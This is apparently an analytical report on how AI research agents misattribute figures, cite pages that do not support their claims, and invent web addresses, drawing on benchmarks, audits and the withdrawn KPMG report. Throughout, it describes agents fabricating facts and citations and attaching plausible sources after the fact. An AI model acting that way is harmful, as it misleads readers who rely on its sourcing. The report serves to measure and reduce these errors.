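Readers who check a hedged figure usually start with the link beside it, but the link may not help. Attribution confusion covers three faults with different causes. The first is tying a fact to the wrong company or measure. For example, an agent that has read about the 160 million dollars Harvey raised in December 2025 could credit the money to Robin AI or report it as Harvey's revenue. The second is citing a real source that can't support the claim. The agent could describe the round correctly but link to an article from February 2025, months before it happened. The third is citing a source that never existed, such as a made-up page on Harvey's website.

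Readers can click a link to check whether the cited page exists, but they have to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim. Mixed-up companies and metrics can be the hardest errors to catch, because the figure is genuine and a reader who searches the cited page for it may well find it.

### Mixed-up companies, figures and names

By the time an agent writes its answer, it has usually gathered several pages of names, dates and amounts of the same kind, and it must match each amount to the right company, period and metric. Lu and colleagues found that models sometimes combined details from different search results. They use this to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong institutions for the ToRL paper. An agent's notes can also leave out the company's name, as in "revenue: 50 million dollars".

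The same mistake occurred in AlphaEval's finance tasks when agents combined tables from several documents. An agent might correctly read that one company had revenue of $50 million and another $30 million, then swap the figures in its own table. Lu and colleagues put the rate of such errors at about 5% in tasks with fewer than 20 data points and about 25% in tasks with more than 100.

They do not specify what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of the figures in a table, a table of 20 figures would have about one in the wrong place and a table of 100 would have about 25. Agents would then be five times as likely to misplace any given figure in the larger table.

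If these percentages are instead shares of tasks with at least one misplaced figure, agents may be no more likely to misplace any given figure in a large table than in a small one. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of misplacing each figure, and gets all of a 20-figure table right 95% of the time. A 100-figure table is like five of these, so the agent would get all of it right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time and misplace at least one figure the other 23% of the time, close to the 25% that Lu and colleagues report. Splitting a large table into small ones would help only if agents become more likely to misplace any given figure as tables grow.

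The 25% is not typical of every agent, either. Some of the models that ran in Codex had near-perfect scores on extracting financial data.

Swapped figures are easy to miss because a swap within a column leaves the total unchanged. The two revenues above add up to 80 million dollars in either order, so adding up the column would not reveal the swap.

Agents also mix up metrics within one company. Startups often publish several user counts, which can differ enormously. One AlphaEval task concerned a healthcare platform that reached 20,000 users but had only 70 core users. Lu and colleagues found that models gave a user count without specifying which kind, or confused the growth rates of different groups.

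Similar company names are another likely cause of mix-ups, but AlphaEval has no separate count of such cases. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, facts tied to the wrong person, organization or place made up 4.5% of the errors, and only some of those would involve similar names.

### Pages that do not support the claim

In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase checked citations in investment research. They sampled 25 S&P 500 companies and had four deep research systems write reports on them in the style of two professional research firms. GPT-5 split each report into single claims, and other OpenAI models compared each claim with the page it cited.

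The table gives the results for both styles. A link counts as uncheckable if it is too general, its content keeps changing or the page will not open.

| Deep research system | Supported by the cited page | Not on the cited page | Link uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% and 83.0% | 11.2% and 10.8% | 2.9% and 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% and 81.0% | 18.5% and 17.2% | 5.9% and 1.7% |
| Gemini | 69.6% and 45.0% | 17.3% and 11.7% | 13.1% and 43.3% |
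| Grok | 53.2% and 40.6% | 34.1% and 45.7% | 12.7% and 13.7% |

Haque and colleagues write in their discussion that 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. But in their results, the share of claims without confirmed support runs from 14% for OpenAI's system in one style to 59% for Grok's in the other. The 10% to 20% range fits the share of claims that were missing from the cited page, but only if one excludes Grok and the links that could not be checked.

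Gemini's two results differ widely although the companies and quarters were the same. In the second style, 43.3% of its claims had links the checker could not use. A link to a company's home page or a live share price leaves the reader to do the research again, even though the link isn't false.

In one report, an agent wrote that the British competition regulator had accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024. The agent linked to the right source, the regulator's own page on the case, but that page gives the closing date as 3 November. A reader who skimmed the page would see Amazon, the commitments and a closed investigation, and might miss the discrepancy. Haque and colleagues call the date a hallucination. The agent may have invented it or picked it up from another page, and only the trajectory would show which.

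A claim can also be true even though the cited page doesn't support it. One agent wrote that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding. Other sources confirmed this, but the page it cited didn't mention the number of shares. The agent may have found the number on another page, or it may have remembered it and then looked for a plausible page to cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites Wallat and colleagues (2024), who found that in answers written from retrieved text, up to 57% of citations were added to fit what the model already remembered.

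Wrong dates like the one in the Amazon case seem to be rare. Haque and colleagues took the numerical claims that were not on the cited page and sorted them by subject. Their percentages correspond to 329 claims, of which 67 concerned lines from financial statements, such as revenue or net income, 50 concerned a segment, product or region, and only 8 were purely about dates. Figures from the wrong year are not among these 8, because they would count under the subject of the figure.

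In seven of the eight sets of reports, numerical claims were supported less often than descriptive ones. This is a problem for company research, where readers mostly want the numbers.

Haque and colleagues also checked the human analysts' reports, but the results are hard to compare. Analysts often give no citations, so GPT-5.2 had to search the web for evidence. For one firm, it confirmed 75.9% of the claims, could not verify 19.4% and judged 4.7% to be wrong. The researchers examined some of these apparent errors, which generally came from rounding or conflicting evidence. The other firm's published percentages add up to only 56%, so at least one must be a misprint.

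The four deep research systems ran on models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer systems may cite more carefully.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google often places a short AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 popular searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a Grok model to split the answers into 98,020 claims and compare those claims with the cited pages.

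The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Of all claims, 7.0% did not appear in the sources, 2.7% contradicted a source, and 1.4% had sources that contradicted each other. The Grok model that judged the claims seems to have been reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

The 7.0% may be too high because Xu and colleagues left out pages from social media and video sites, whose text they could not reliably collect. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone account for nearly 13% of the citations. A fact that an answer took correctly from a YouTube video would look unsupported.

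The test also makes the answers look better than they are, because the Grok model passed a claim if any page cited in the answer supported it. Haque and colleagues used a stricter test, which compared each claim only with its own link. This difference in method may explain part of the gap between Google's 11% and the 14% to 59% for deep research systems, though investment reports are also harder to write than short answers to popular searches.

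Claims rated as loosely supported, which make up 4.4% of the total and count as passes, can include outdated facts. One answer said the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., but a source had given that time for the 2025 ceremony. An agent that gave last year's revenue as this year's would make the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues also scored websites for credibility. The sites that Google's answers cited for business and finance averaged 0.751 out of 1, the second-highest score among 19 subjects. But the researchers found that source quality had little to do with whether the claims matched the sources. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper printed the claim.

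### Addresses that never existed

In one case reported by Haque and colleagues, an agent correctly wrote that Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, was buying the engineering software company Ansys for about 35 billion dollars. But the address it cited, on the site of the press release service PR Newswire, produced an error. The researchers found no trace of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The address consisted of the site's name followed by the two companies' names and the word "acquisition", which is what a person might type when guessing.

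Rao and colleagues used the same archive to check web addresses in bulk. They took 23,269 addresses from the answers that ten models and deep research systems had given to the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench, a general test of research agents. Their program requested each address much as a browser would, and counted it as broken if the site returned an error or did not respond. It did not count addresses as broken when the site refused access, because many sites block programs but show the page to people.

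The program then looked up each broken address in the archive. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link was merely dead. If it had none, the researchers classed the address as invented. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Broken | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
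| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Across all ten, 3% to 13% of the cited web addresses were apparently invented. These percentages understate the problem for long reports, which cite more addresses. Gemini's deep research system cited about 113 per question, so its average report had about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's system cited about 41, of which one or two were invented.

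Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems invent addresses more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two deep research systems, and Gemini's accounts for most of the difference. The rate for OpenAI's was 3.5%, lower than the average for ordinary models.

A search engine's index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a model that copies addresses from search results will occasionally cite one. Four of OpenAI's ordinary models never did, as all of their broken addresses, about 109, were missing from the archive. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote some addresses without taking them from search results. They suggest that deep research systems may blend parts of addresses they have seen into a new one that looks right. They could not test either idea without access to the products' internal workings.

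Some addresses that the researchers classed as invented may have belonged to real pages that the archive never copied. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, mainly because they excluded sites that refused access, but gaps in the archive would make the rates too high. The method is probably least reliable for small companies, because the archive is less likely to have copied their pages before the pages disappeared.

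In a second test, the researchers collected 168,021 web addresses from three newer models that answered questions in 32 fields. Business had the lowest share of broken addresses, 5.4%, and theology the highest, 11.4%. The low rate for business is mildly good news for company research, but the test is weak evidence of how often models invent addresses. The researchers took the addresses from the records of the models' search tools instead of the finished answers, so many of the broken ones were probably dead links in the search results.

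### A tool that checks addresses

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a program called urlhealth, which a model can run on its own citations. It labels each web address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. If an address is broken, the model can search for another and check that one too.

They tested it with three models on 435 questions. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another table in the paper, the combined share of dead and invented addresses is 2.4% for GPT-5.1, perhaps because that table also counts addresses the model later replaced.

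The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 such addresses from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same rate holds here, the true share of broken links is one or two percentage points higher. Even with that correction, the improvement is large for GPT-5.1 and modest for Claude.

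A model also has to act on the warnings. In an early trial with the much smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the final addresses were still broken. The model ran the check but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

The program checks only whether a page exists. The regulator's page on Amazon would pass, as would the page that never mentioned Amazon's shares. A model required to supply a working link could even replace an invented address with a real page that does not support the claim. The reader would then have to read the page to find the problem, whereas a dead link reveals one with a single click. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

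### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on customer service and on AI that carries out tasks by itself. On 12 June 2026, GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation of the report. According to GPTZero, only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate.

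InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, reports that 28 of the other 40 had altered details and 12 were too vague to check. Fortune (2026) describes similar errors in academic papers, where a model had started from a real paper and then guessed an author's first name from an initial, dropped a coauthor or reworded the title. These altered references are harder to classify than a broken link, because a patient reader may still find the original.

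More seriously, about half of the KPMG report's claims were made up or wrongly attributed to companies, according to InternetUA. KPMG wrote that the airline Emirates had a chatbot named Sara that could change bookings by itself, but Sara is a mobile assistant from 2023 that cannot do this. The report also described AI agents at the Swiss bank UBS and AI tools for planning low-carbon journeys on the Swiss railways. UBS called the account factually incorrect, and the railways denied the claim about them.

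The Emirates claim combines a real company and a real product with an ability the product lacks. Someone who searched for "Emirates Sara" would find enough to believe the claim.

KPMG withdrew its AI report after UBS, the NHS and others said its claims were untrue (Constantin, 2026). The Decoder reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors and that all the organizations named disputed the claims about them.

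Nobody outside KPMG knows how its staff wrote the report. GPTZero thinks that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool mixed up sources, exaggerated claims and added references to AI agents where the sources had none. It suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the results. This would explain the Emirates case well, but GPTZero is guessing from the finished text, and it sells a product for finding such errors. KPMG's spokesperson said that the firm expects its people to follow its AI guidelines, which include human checks of content and sources. The statement does not confirm that anyone used AI, though Going Concern, a news site for accountants, took it as a sign that the accusations had substance. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

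The case is therefore better evidence of what such errors look like in a published report than of how an agent makes them. It may not be isolated. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described invented citations and footnotes in several reports by another large accounting firm.

GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warned that people and AI systems would repeat the errors because they trust large consulting firms. InternetUA reports that false claims from the KPMG report had already appeared in ChatGPT and Gemini. While KPMG's report was online, an agent could have repeated the false claim about Emirates and cited a working link that supported it.

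## How does an early mistake reach the final report?

A false claim can also spread within a single piece of research. Suppose an agent reads an article from February 2025 and writes "Harvey: valued at 3 billion dollars" in its notes, without the date. It later uses the figure to rank Harvey among its competitors and to compare the company's value with its revenue. The report then contains three wrong statements, although the agent made only one mistake and reasoned correctly from it.

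The report would look the same if the agent had noted the current figure and then written the old one from memory. Only the trajectory can show which happened. A correct answer doesn't prove the research was sound. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts searched 2,790 trajectories for errors that affected the path to the answer. They found at least one in 67.7% of all trajectories and in 36.9% of the successful ones. In later steps, agents often treated their earlier claims as established facts.

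Many other mistakes do no lasting harm. In a paper for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge every step taken by the agent MiroThinker-30B on two benchmarks. On GAIA, GPT-5 found faults in 72% of the steps, such as typing a page's address into a search engine instead of opening the page, yet the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of the steps had faults, but the agent answered 17% of the questions correctly. When a search fails, the agent sees an error message or an empty list and can try something else, but nothing similar alerts it to a wrong figure in its notes.

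### Splitting a trajectory into claims and actions

A paragraph of an agent's notes can mix true statements, false ones and plans, so auditors divide it before judging it. Zhan and colleagues used a language model to split each request into single conditions, each plan into single actions, and each summary or report into single claims. For example, a statement that Meta lists research jobs in Menlo Park and Seattle becomes two claims, because one could be true and the other false.

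Two people checked this process by hand on 20 trajectories, with an average of 155 actions and 286 claims. In the first round, they found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed. The researchers revised their instructions to the model, and by the third round the figure was about 4%. They seem to have used the same 20 trajectories each time, so the process may be less accurate on new ones.

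### Four categories of failure

Zhan and colleagues sort failures into four categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A claim is fabricated or misattributed | The report gives a market share that no retrieved page contains |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves useful evidence and does not use it | It finds Harvey's December announcement but reports the February round |
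| Intent | The plan drops a condition or strays from the request | It looks up Meta's worldwide revenue instead of revenue in the United States and Canada |
| Propagation | A later action relies on an earlier unsupported claim | It searches for the investors in a funding round that never took place |

The researchers call all four "hallucinations", but an agent that overlooks a page or a condition has not made anything up.

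To separate misattributed claims from fabricated ones, they compare each cited claim in a report first with the pages it cites and then, if necessary, with everything the agent retrieved. The grounding score is the share of claims with either fault:

grounding score = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims

If 20 of 200 claims are fabricated and 24 are misattributed, the score is 44 ÷ 200, or 22%. A lower score is better.

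To score unused evidence, the researchers group retrieved passages with similar content into clusters and rank the clusters by relevance to the request. The penalty for ignoring a cluster is the number of passages in it, multiplied by the number of less relevant clusters the agent used, divided by the ignored cluster's rank. For example, an agent that ignored a second-ranked cluster of three passages but used ten lower-ranked clusters would get a penalty of 3 × 10 ÷ 2 = 15. The researchers then add up the penalties and divide the total by an estimate of the worst possible total, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

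The table shows the main results for six deep research systems. The grounding scores come from unrounded figures.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Grounding score | Conditions neglected | Actions that relied on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
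| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six systems have almost the same grounding score but make different mixes of errors. For example, OpenAI's system fabricated more claims than Perplexity's but misattributed fewer. A reader can usually repair a misattribution more easily than a fabrication, because another page the agent found may support the claim. Salesforce's system did best on unused evidence (0.10) and Grok's did worst (0.48), though Salesforce's may have done well partly because it retrieved less and so had less to overlook.

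These rates do not apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers chose tasks that provoke errors. They ran two open-source agents on 322 candidate tasks, kept the 75 with the worst average scores, and added the 25 unanswerable questions. An agent asked for a large company's latest revenue would probably make fewer of these errors, but the test can't show how many fewer.

### Early errors and neglected evidence

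At most 1.8% of the actions relied on an earlier error. In a trajectory of 155 actions, that is about three, but three misdirected searches could still determine the content of a short report.

Zhan and colleagues traced chains of errors in the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce systems, the only ones that displayed enough of their intermediate work. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the trajectory. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because an early error has more later steps to affect.

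The links in these chains are also uncertain. The researchers inferred a link between two unsupported claims when a language model judged that the earlier claim implied the later one. But a web-searching model that remembers a false fact can state it twice without basing the second statement on the first.

The researchers also describe an "anchor effect", in which agents used far more of what they found early than of what they found late, even when the later pages were more relevant. An agent that first found Harvey's February round might therefore keep using it after finding the December one. A weakness of the measurement is that it rates relevance but not novelty, so a late page that repeats known facts counts as relevant even though the agent has little reason to use it.

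In AlphaEval's finance tasks, by contrast, Lu and colleagues saw models favor the documents they read later. The order in which an agent reads its sources probably matters, but whether it favors earlier or later ones may depend on the system and the task.

The second pattern is "homogeneity bias", a preference for information that many passages repeat. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. This bias would harm company research, where dozens of old articles can repeat last year's valuation while a single press release gives the new one.

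Chance could produce this gap, however. The researchers count a cluster as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a large cluster has more chances to count. Suppose small clusters contain one passage, large ones contain two, and agents pick passages at random. If agents ignore 83.6% of the small clusters, they will ignore about 70% of the large ones (0.836² ≈ 0.70). This gap of about 14 percentage points is larger than the one the researchers found, so their result doesn't prove the bias, though it remains plausible.

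Both patterns persisted when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's system. The share of propagated errors that came late in the trajectory fell only from 43.4% to 42.7%, and the use of early evidence barely changed. This suggests that the scaffold contributes to both patterns, although the trial covered only 20 tasks.

Yu and colleagues looked for combinations of faults in 100 reports from each of two deep research systems. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, strayed from the request in 51 reports and included unsupported claims in 25. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, strayed in 7 and included unsupported claims in 80. The researchers suggest that in Step's reports, ignoring a conflict between sources can combine with invented content in a cascade of errors. Of the 23 Step reports that ignored a conflict or relied too much on one source, 18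 (78%) also contained unsupported claims. That is about the same as the 80% rate across all Step's reports, so the two faults coincided no more often than chance would predict. The overlap was stronger in Open's reports, where 9 of the 10 that ignored a conflict also had unsupported claims, compared with 25 of all 100. Neither system's counts show which fault came first.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

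Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, a searcher retrieves and shortens pages, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Facts and citations can be lost at each handover.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge compares each sentence an agent wrote only with the material that agent received. If a researcher agent accurately repeats a searcher agent's mistake, only the searcher fails the test. The judge goes through four questions in order and stops at the first "no".

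| Question about the sentence | Error if the answer is no | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's input support it? | Hallucination | A search summary described plans that none of the pages mentioned |
| Does the supporting input have a source? | Uncited input reliance | A point about AI investment models came from a note without a citation |
| Does the sentence have a citation? | Uncited output | A statement about Berkshire Hathaway's holdings lost the link to its 1992 shareholder letter |
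| Do the citations cover everything in it? | Insufficient citations | A press release supported PwC's 1 billion dollar AI investment but not the percentage of its income given beside it |

The PwC example comes from the researcher's notes. The percentage was in other documents the researcher had read, including a LinkedIn post, but the note did not cite them.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to three systems on 20 tasks. These are the results for AI-Q.

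| Agent and output | Share with an error |
|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts copied from one page | 3.8% |
| Searcher: summaries of several pages | 62.0% |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9% |

A word-for-word extract can go wrong only by leaving out necessary context, while a summary can also combine pages incorrectly or add information that isn't in them. Summaries of single pages were much more accurate than AI-Q's, with errors in 0.9% of sentences from the MS-Agent system and 14.9% from TrajectoryKit.

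Besides the number of pages, the systems differ in how their summaries were written. Tavily, an outside search service, wrote AI-Q's summaries from its top three results, while the other two systems used their own models. Within AI-Q, the researcher ran on a small open model and the orchestrator on GPT-5.2, so the researcher's higher error rate may reflect a weaker model rather than a harder task.

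### Which agent introduced the final errors?

Hirsch and colleagues then traced the faulty sentences in the final reports back through the agents. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose in the orchestrator, 14.8% in the researcher and 0.4% in the searcher. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit.

The searcher's summaries had errors in 62.0% of their sentences but accounted for almost none of the report's errors, partly because much of what a searcher writes never reaches the report. The tracing also starts at the report and stops at the first agent that fails the test. If the searcher invents a claim and the orchestrator later drops its citation, only the orchestrator's error counts. The 84.7% is therefore the share of the report's errors in which the orchestrator made a mistake of its own. Some of those sentences may also contain an earlier mistake that the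 tracing never reached.

Most of the errors made by AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations. About 30% of its 200 errors were hallucinations, or roughly a quarter of all the errors traced in AI-Q's reports. TrajectoryKit ran on a small model throughout, and 95% of its final errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that did not contain it.

In one of the errors that did start earlier, Tavily's summary included a claim that a new United States Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to real articles, and the orchestrator put both the claim and the links in the report.

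In another case, closer to market research, a researcher's note put infrastructure at 6% to 7% of the assets of large investors linked to public pensions, and at about 9% for public pension reserve funds. The figures came from other documents, but the note cited only an OECD report that did not support them. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation unchanged, so checking only the orchestrator's work would have found nothing wrong.

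An orchestrator can also make an error harder to see. One researcher invented detailed commands for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator replaced the commands with a general statement that the service supported such schedules, which was also false, and kept the citation.

The test covers only running text, so in company research it would miss figures in the wrong cells of a table. The judge's labels also matched human reviewers' labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

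### Two changes to AI-Q

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes separately on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited sources, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their claims.

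| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points without lowering report quality. The gains are uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. A task-by-task comparison might be more precise, but the researchers do not report one.

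The tracing gives better evidence that the instruction worked as intended. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the errors attributed to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share of all final errors also fell, from 84.7% to 77.0%, while the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. These are shares, so the rise does not mean that the researcher got worse.

### Why flagged steps are not an error rate

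*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 web research tasks each, using the same scaffold. Many tasks asked for several answers. An LLM judge checked each answer against the pages it cited and marked 3,374 of 7,685 answers (44%) as incorrect. An answer could be marked incorrect just because a citation was missing.

Two more LLM judges then examined the steps of each run, and one of them also settled disagreements. Their input included the final answers and identified the incorrect ones. Of 42,658 steps, 14,734 contained something to assess, and the judges flagged 6,545 of those. They sorted all but 42 of the flagged steps into ten categories.

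| Category | Flagged steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation: a candidate fails a stated requirement | 2,124 | 32.7% |
| Insufficient evidence: the text is too incomplete to establish a claim | 1,782 | 27.4% |
| Missing required field: a necessary detail or source is absent | 1,222 | 18.8% |
| Formatting or mapping error: information is in the wrong format or place | 1 | under 0.1% |
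| Wrong entity; source not supporting the claim; unsuitable source; wrong count or grouping; wrong period or scope; other | 1,374 together | 21.1% |

Models with similar scores could differ in their mix of errors. DeepSeek V3.2 and V4-Flash both scored about 54 out of 100, but constraint violations made up 21% of V3.2's flagged steps and 34% of V4-Flash's.

The error categories cannot show how common attribution confusion is. They include only one mapping error, but the judges labelled another case of a figure attached to the wrong item "source not supporting". In that published example, a web page listed the rental price of an A100 computer chip as 3.09 dollars an hour and that of its 80-gigabyte version as 3.18 dollars. Qwen3.6-Flash gave 3.09 dollars for the 80-gigabyte version.

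The judges flagged 6,545 of the 14,734 steps (44%), but a flagged step was not necessarily a mistake by the agent. The judges could flag a step because the agent had opened a page about a product that did not meet the requirements. Opening such a page is a normal part of research, and the agent may have rejected the product afterwards. Of the flagged steps, 2,881 had no link to an incorrect answer.

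Liu and colleagues had people review all 2,642 steps of 100 runs to test the difference. The reviewers counted an error only if the agent explicitly adopted a wrong interpretation or conclusion. They found no errors, although the judges had flagged 349 steps. Yet at least 55 of the 100 runs ended with an answer that the first judge had marked incorrect. The models may have made the mistakes while writing their final answers, which the review did not cover, or the reviewers' definition of an error may have been too narrow. The experts who found errors in 67.7% of trajectories used a broader definition, which included relying on an unsupported claim, and also examined the final step.

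### What the audits can show about cause

The claim about the Space Force's databases shows how the three methods differ. Hirsch and colleagues could show that it first appeared in the search summary because they had the exact text that passed between the agents. Their method requires a system that records every handover.

The method of Zhan and colleagues uses only what a product displays. It would classify the report's claim as fabricated because no retrieved page supported it. If the product also displayed the search summary, the method could link the claim to that summary, but the link would be based on their similar meaning.

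In LongSearchEval, the judges might flag the step in which the agent read the Space Force pages and link it to the false answer, even though the pages were accurate. People confirmed that in 311 of 317 such links, the step and the answer shared a specific feature, such as a name or a price, so the links are a good guide to where a reviewer should look. But the error may not have begun at the earliest linked step, which was the sixth in the median run.

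To show that an early mistake caused an error in the final report, researchers would have to correct that mistake alone and rerun the remaining steps to see whether the error disappeared. None of the three teams did this. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes and ran the system again, but they replaced all the notes at once.

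## How often do agents get company and market facts wrong, and why do the published rates differ?

Published failure rates for web-search agents vary widely. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash got 4.4% of its answers wrong. In FinFIRST, a test of financial search by Wang and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 failed 62.6% of its tasks. The two tests cover different models and subjects, and they also define failure differently. In the news test, a chatbot failed if it chose a wrong option out of five. In FinFIRST, a model failed if its answer was missing even one required figure, source or calculation.

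### FinFIRST's results

Wang and colleagues gave 15 models the same tools: web search, a page reader and Python. Companies are the most common subject of the 123 tasks, and 61.8% of the tasks require a calculation. Finance experts divided the tasks into 701 requirements (an average of 5.7 per task), such as naming the right document or extracting the right figure. A model earns partial credit for each requirement it meets but completes a task only if it meets all of them.

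The researchers also counted answers that were correct but not fully supported. For most tasks, an answer is correct if it meets every requirement for the calculation and the final result. It is fully supported if it also meets every requirement for the underlying figures and sources. The unsupported-correct rate is the share of correct answers that lack full support:

unsupported-correct rate = correct answers with incomplete evidence ÷ all correct answers

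Across the 15 models, 201 of 1,150 correct answers had incomplete evidence, or 17.48%. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Requirements met | Tasks completed | Correct answers with incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 69.11% | 9 of 91 (9.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 71.54% | 8 of 92 (8.7%) |
| Kimi K3 | 84.45% | 59.35% | 19 of 89 (21.3%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.31% | 61.79% | 11 of 84 (13.1%) |
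| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.89% | 44.72% | 27 of 78 (34.6%) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 63.05% | 37.40% | 12 of 57 (21.1%) |

Claude Opus 5 met the most requirements, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks, 88 to Claude's 85. With one run per model and a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, the test can't show which is better.

Claude Opus 5 met every requirement in 69% of the tasks. If it had missed requirements at random, that figure would have been only about 47% (0.8759^5.7), so the answers that failed often had several faults.

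The gap between partial credit and full success can be much wider. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested them on office work with thousands of messy files. It found in June 2026 that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

A single run can produce several correct figures, any of which could be reported as the model's error rate. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 14.55% of the requirements in FinFIRST. It gave a wrong answer on 26 of the 118 tasks for which the researchers could separate the answer from the evidence (22.0%), and it failed to complete 35 of the 123 tasks overall (28.5%). The researchers counted six tasks with no output among those 35 failures. Excluding them leaves 29 failures in 117 tasks (24.8%).

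The unsupported-correct rate is a poor measure of accuracy. It is almost the same for Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3, although Kimi K3 gave 89 correct answers and MiniMax-M3 only 57. A high rate also doesn't prove that a model guessed. The LLM judge saw the question, the requirements and the final response, so a model that found the right document but didn't name it would lose credit. This may explain much of Gemini 3.7 Flash's high rate, since the model met 81.19% of the requirements for finding information (weighted by points) but only 66.62% of those for sources. Whether a model guessed or failed to name its source, the answer is hard for the reader to check.

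All 15 models scored lower on calculations and final answers than on finding information, by 5.27 to 21.80 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call this a consistent bottleneck, but some of the gap comes from the scoring. If a model uses the wrong market total in the question about Meta, it loses 20 points for the figure and another 10 each for the division and the result, even if its arithmetic is correct.

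Even on the easy tasks, which need only a direct search or a few steps, the models completed 60.55% on average, compared with 47.71% of the hard ones. They completed 58.54% of tasks that needed one source and 46.94% of those that needed several. These averages include weak models, and a missing source is enough to fail a task.

### Converting shares of errors into rates

The share of answers with a given type of error is that type's share of all errors multiplied by the overall error rate. Suzgun and colleagues found 1,497 errors in 12,600 answers, an error rate of 11.9%. The 581 retrieval failures made up 38.8% of the errors but occurred in only 4.6% of the answers (0.388 × 0.119 ≈ 0.046). The 27 errors about time made up 1.8% of the errors and occurred in 0.2% of the answers.

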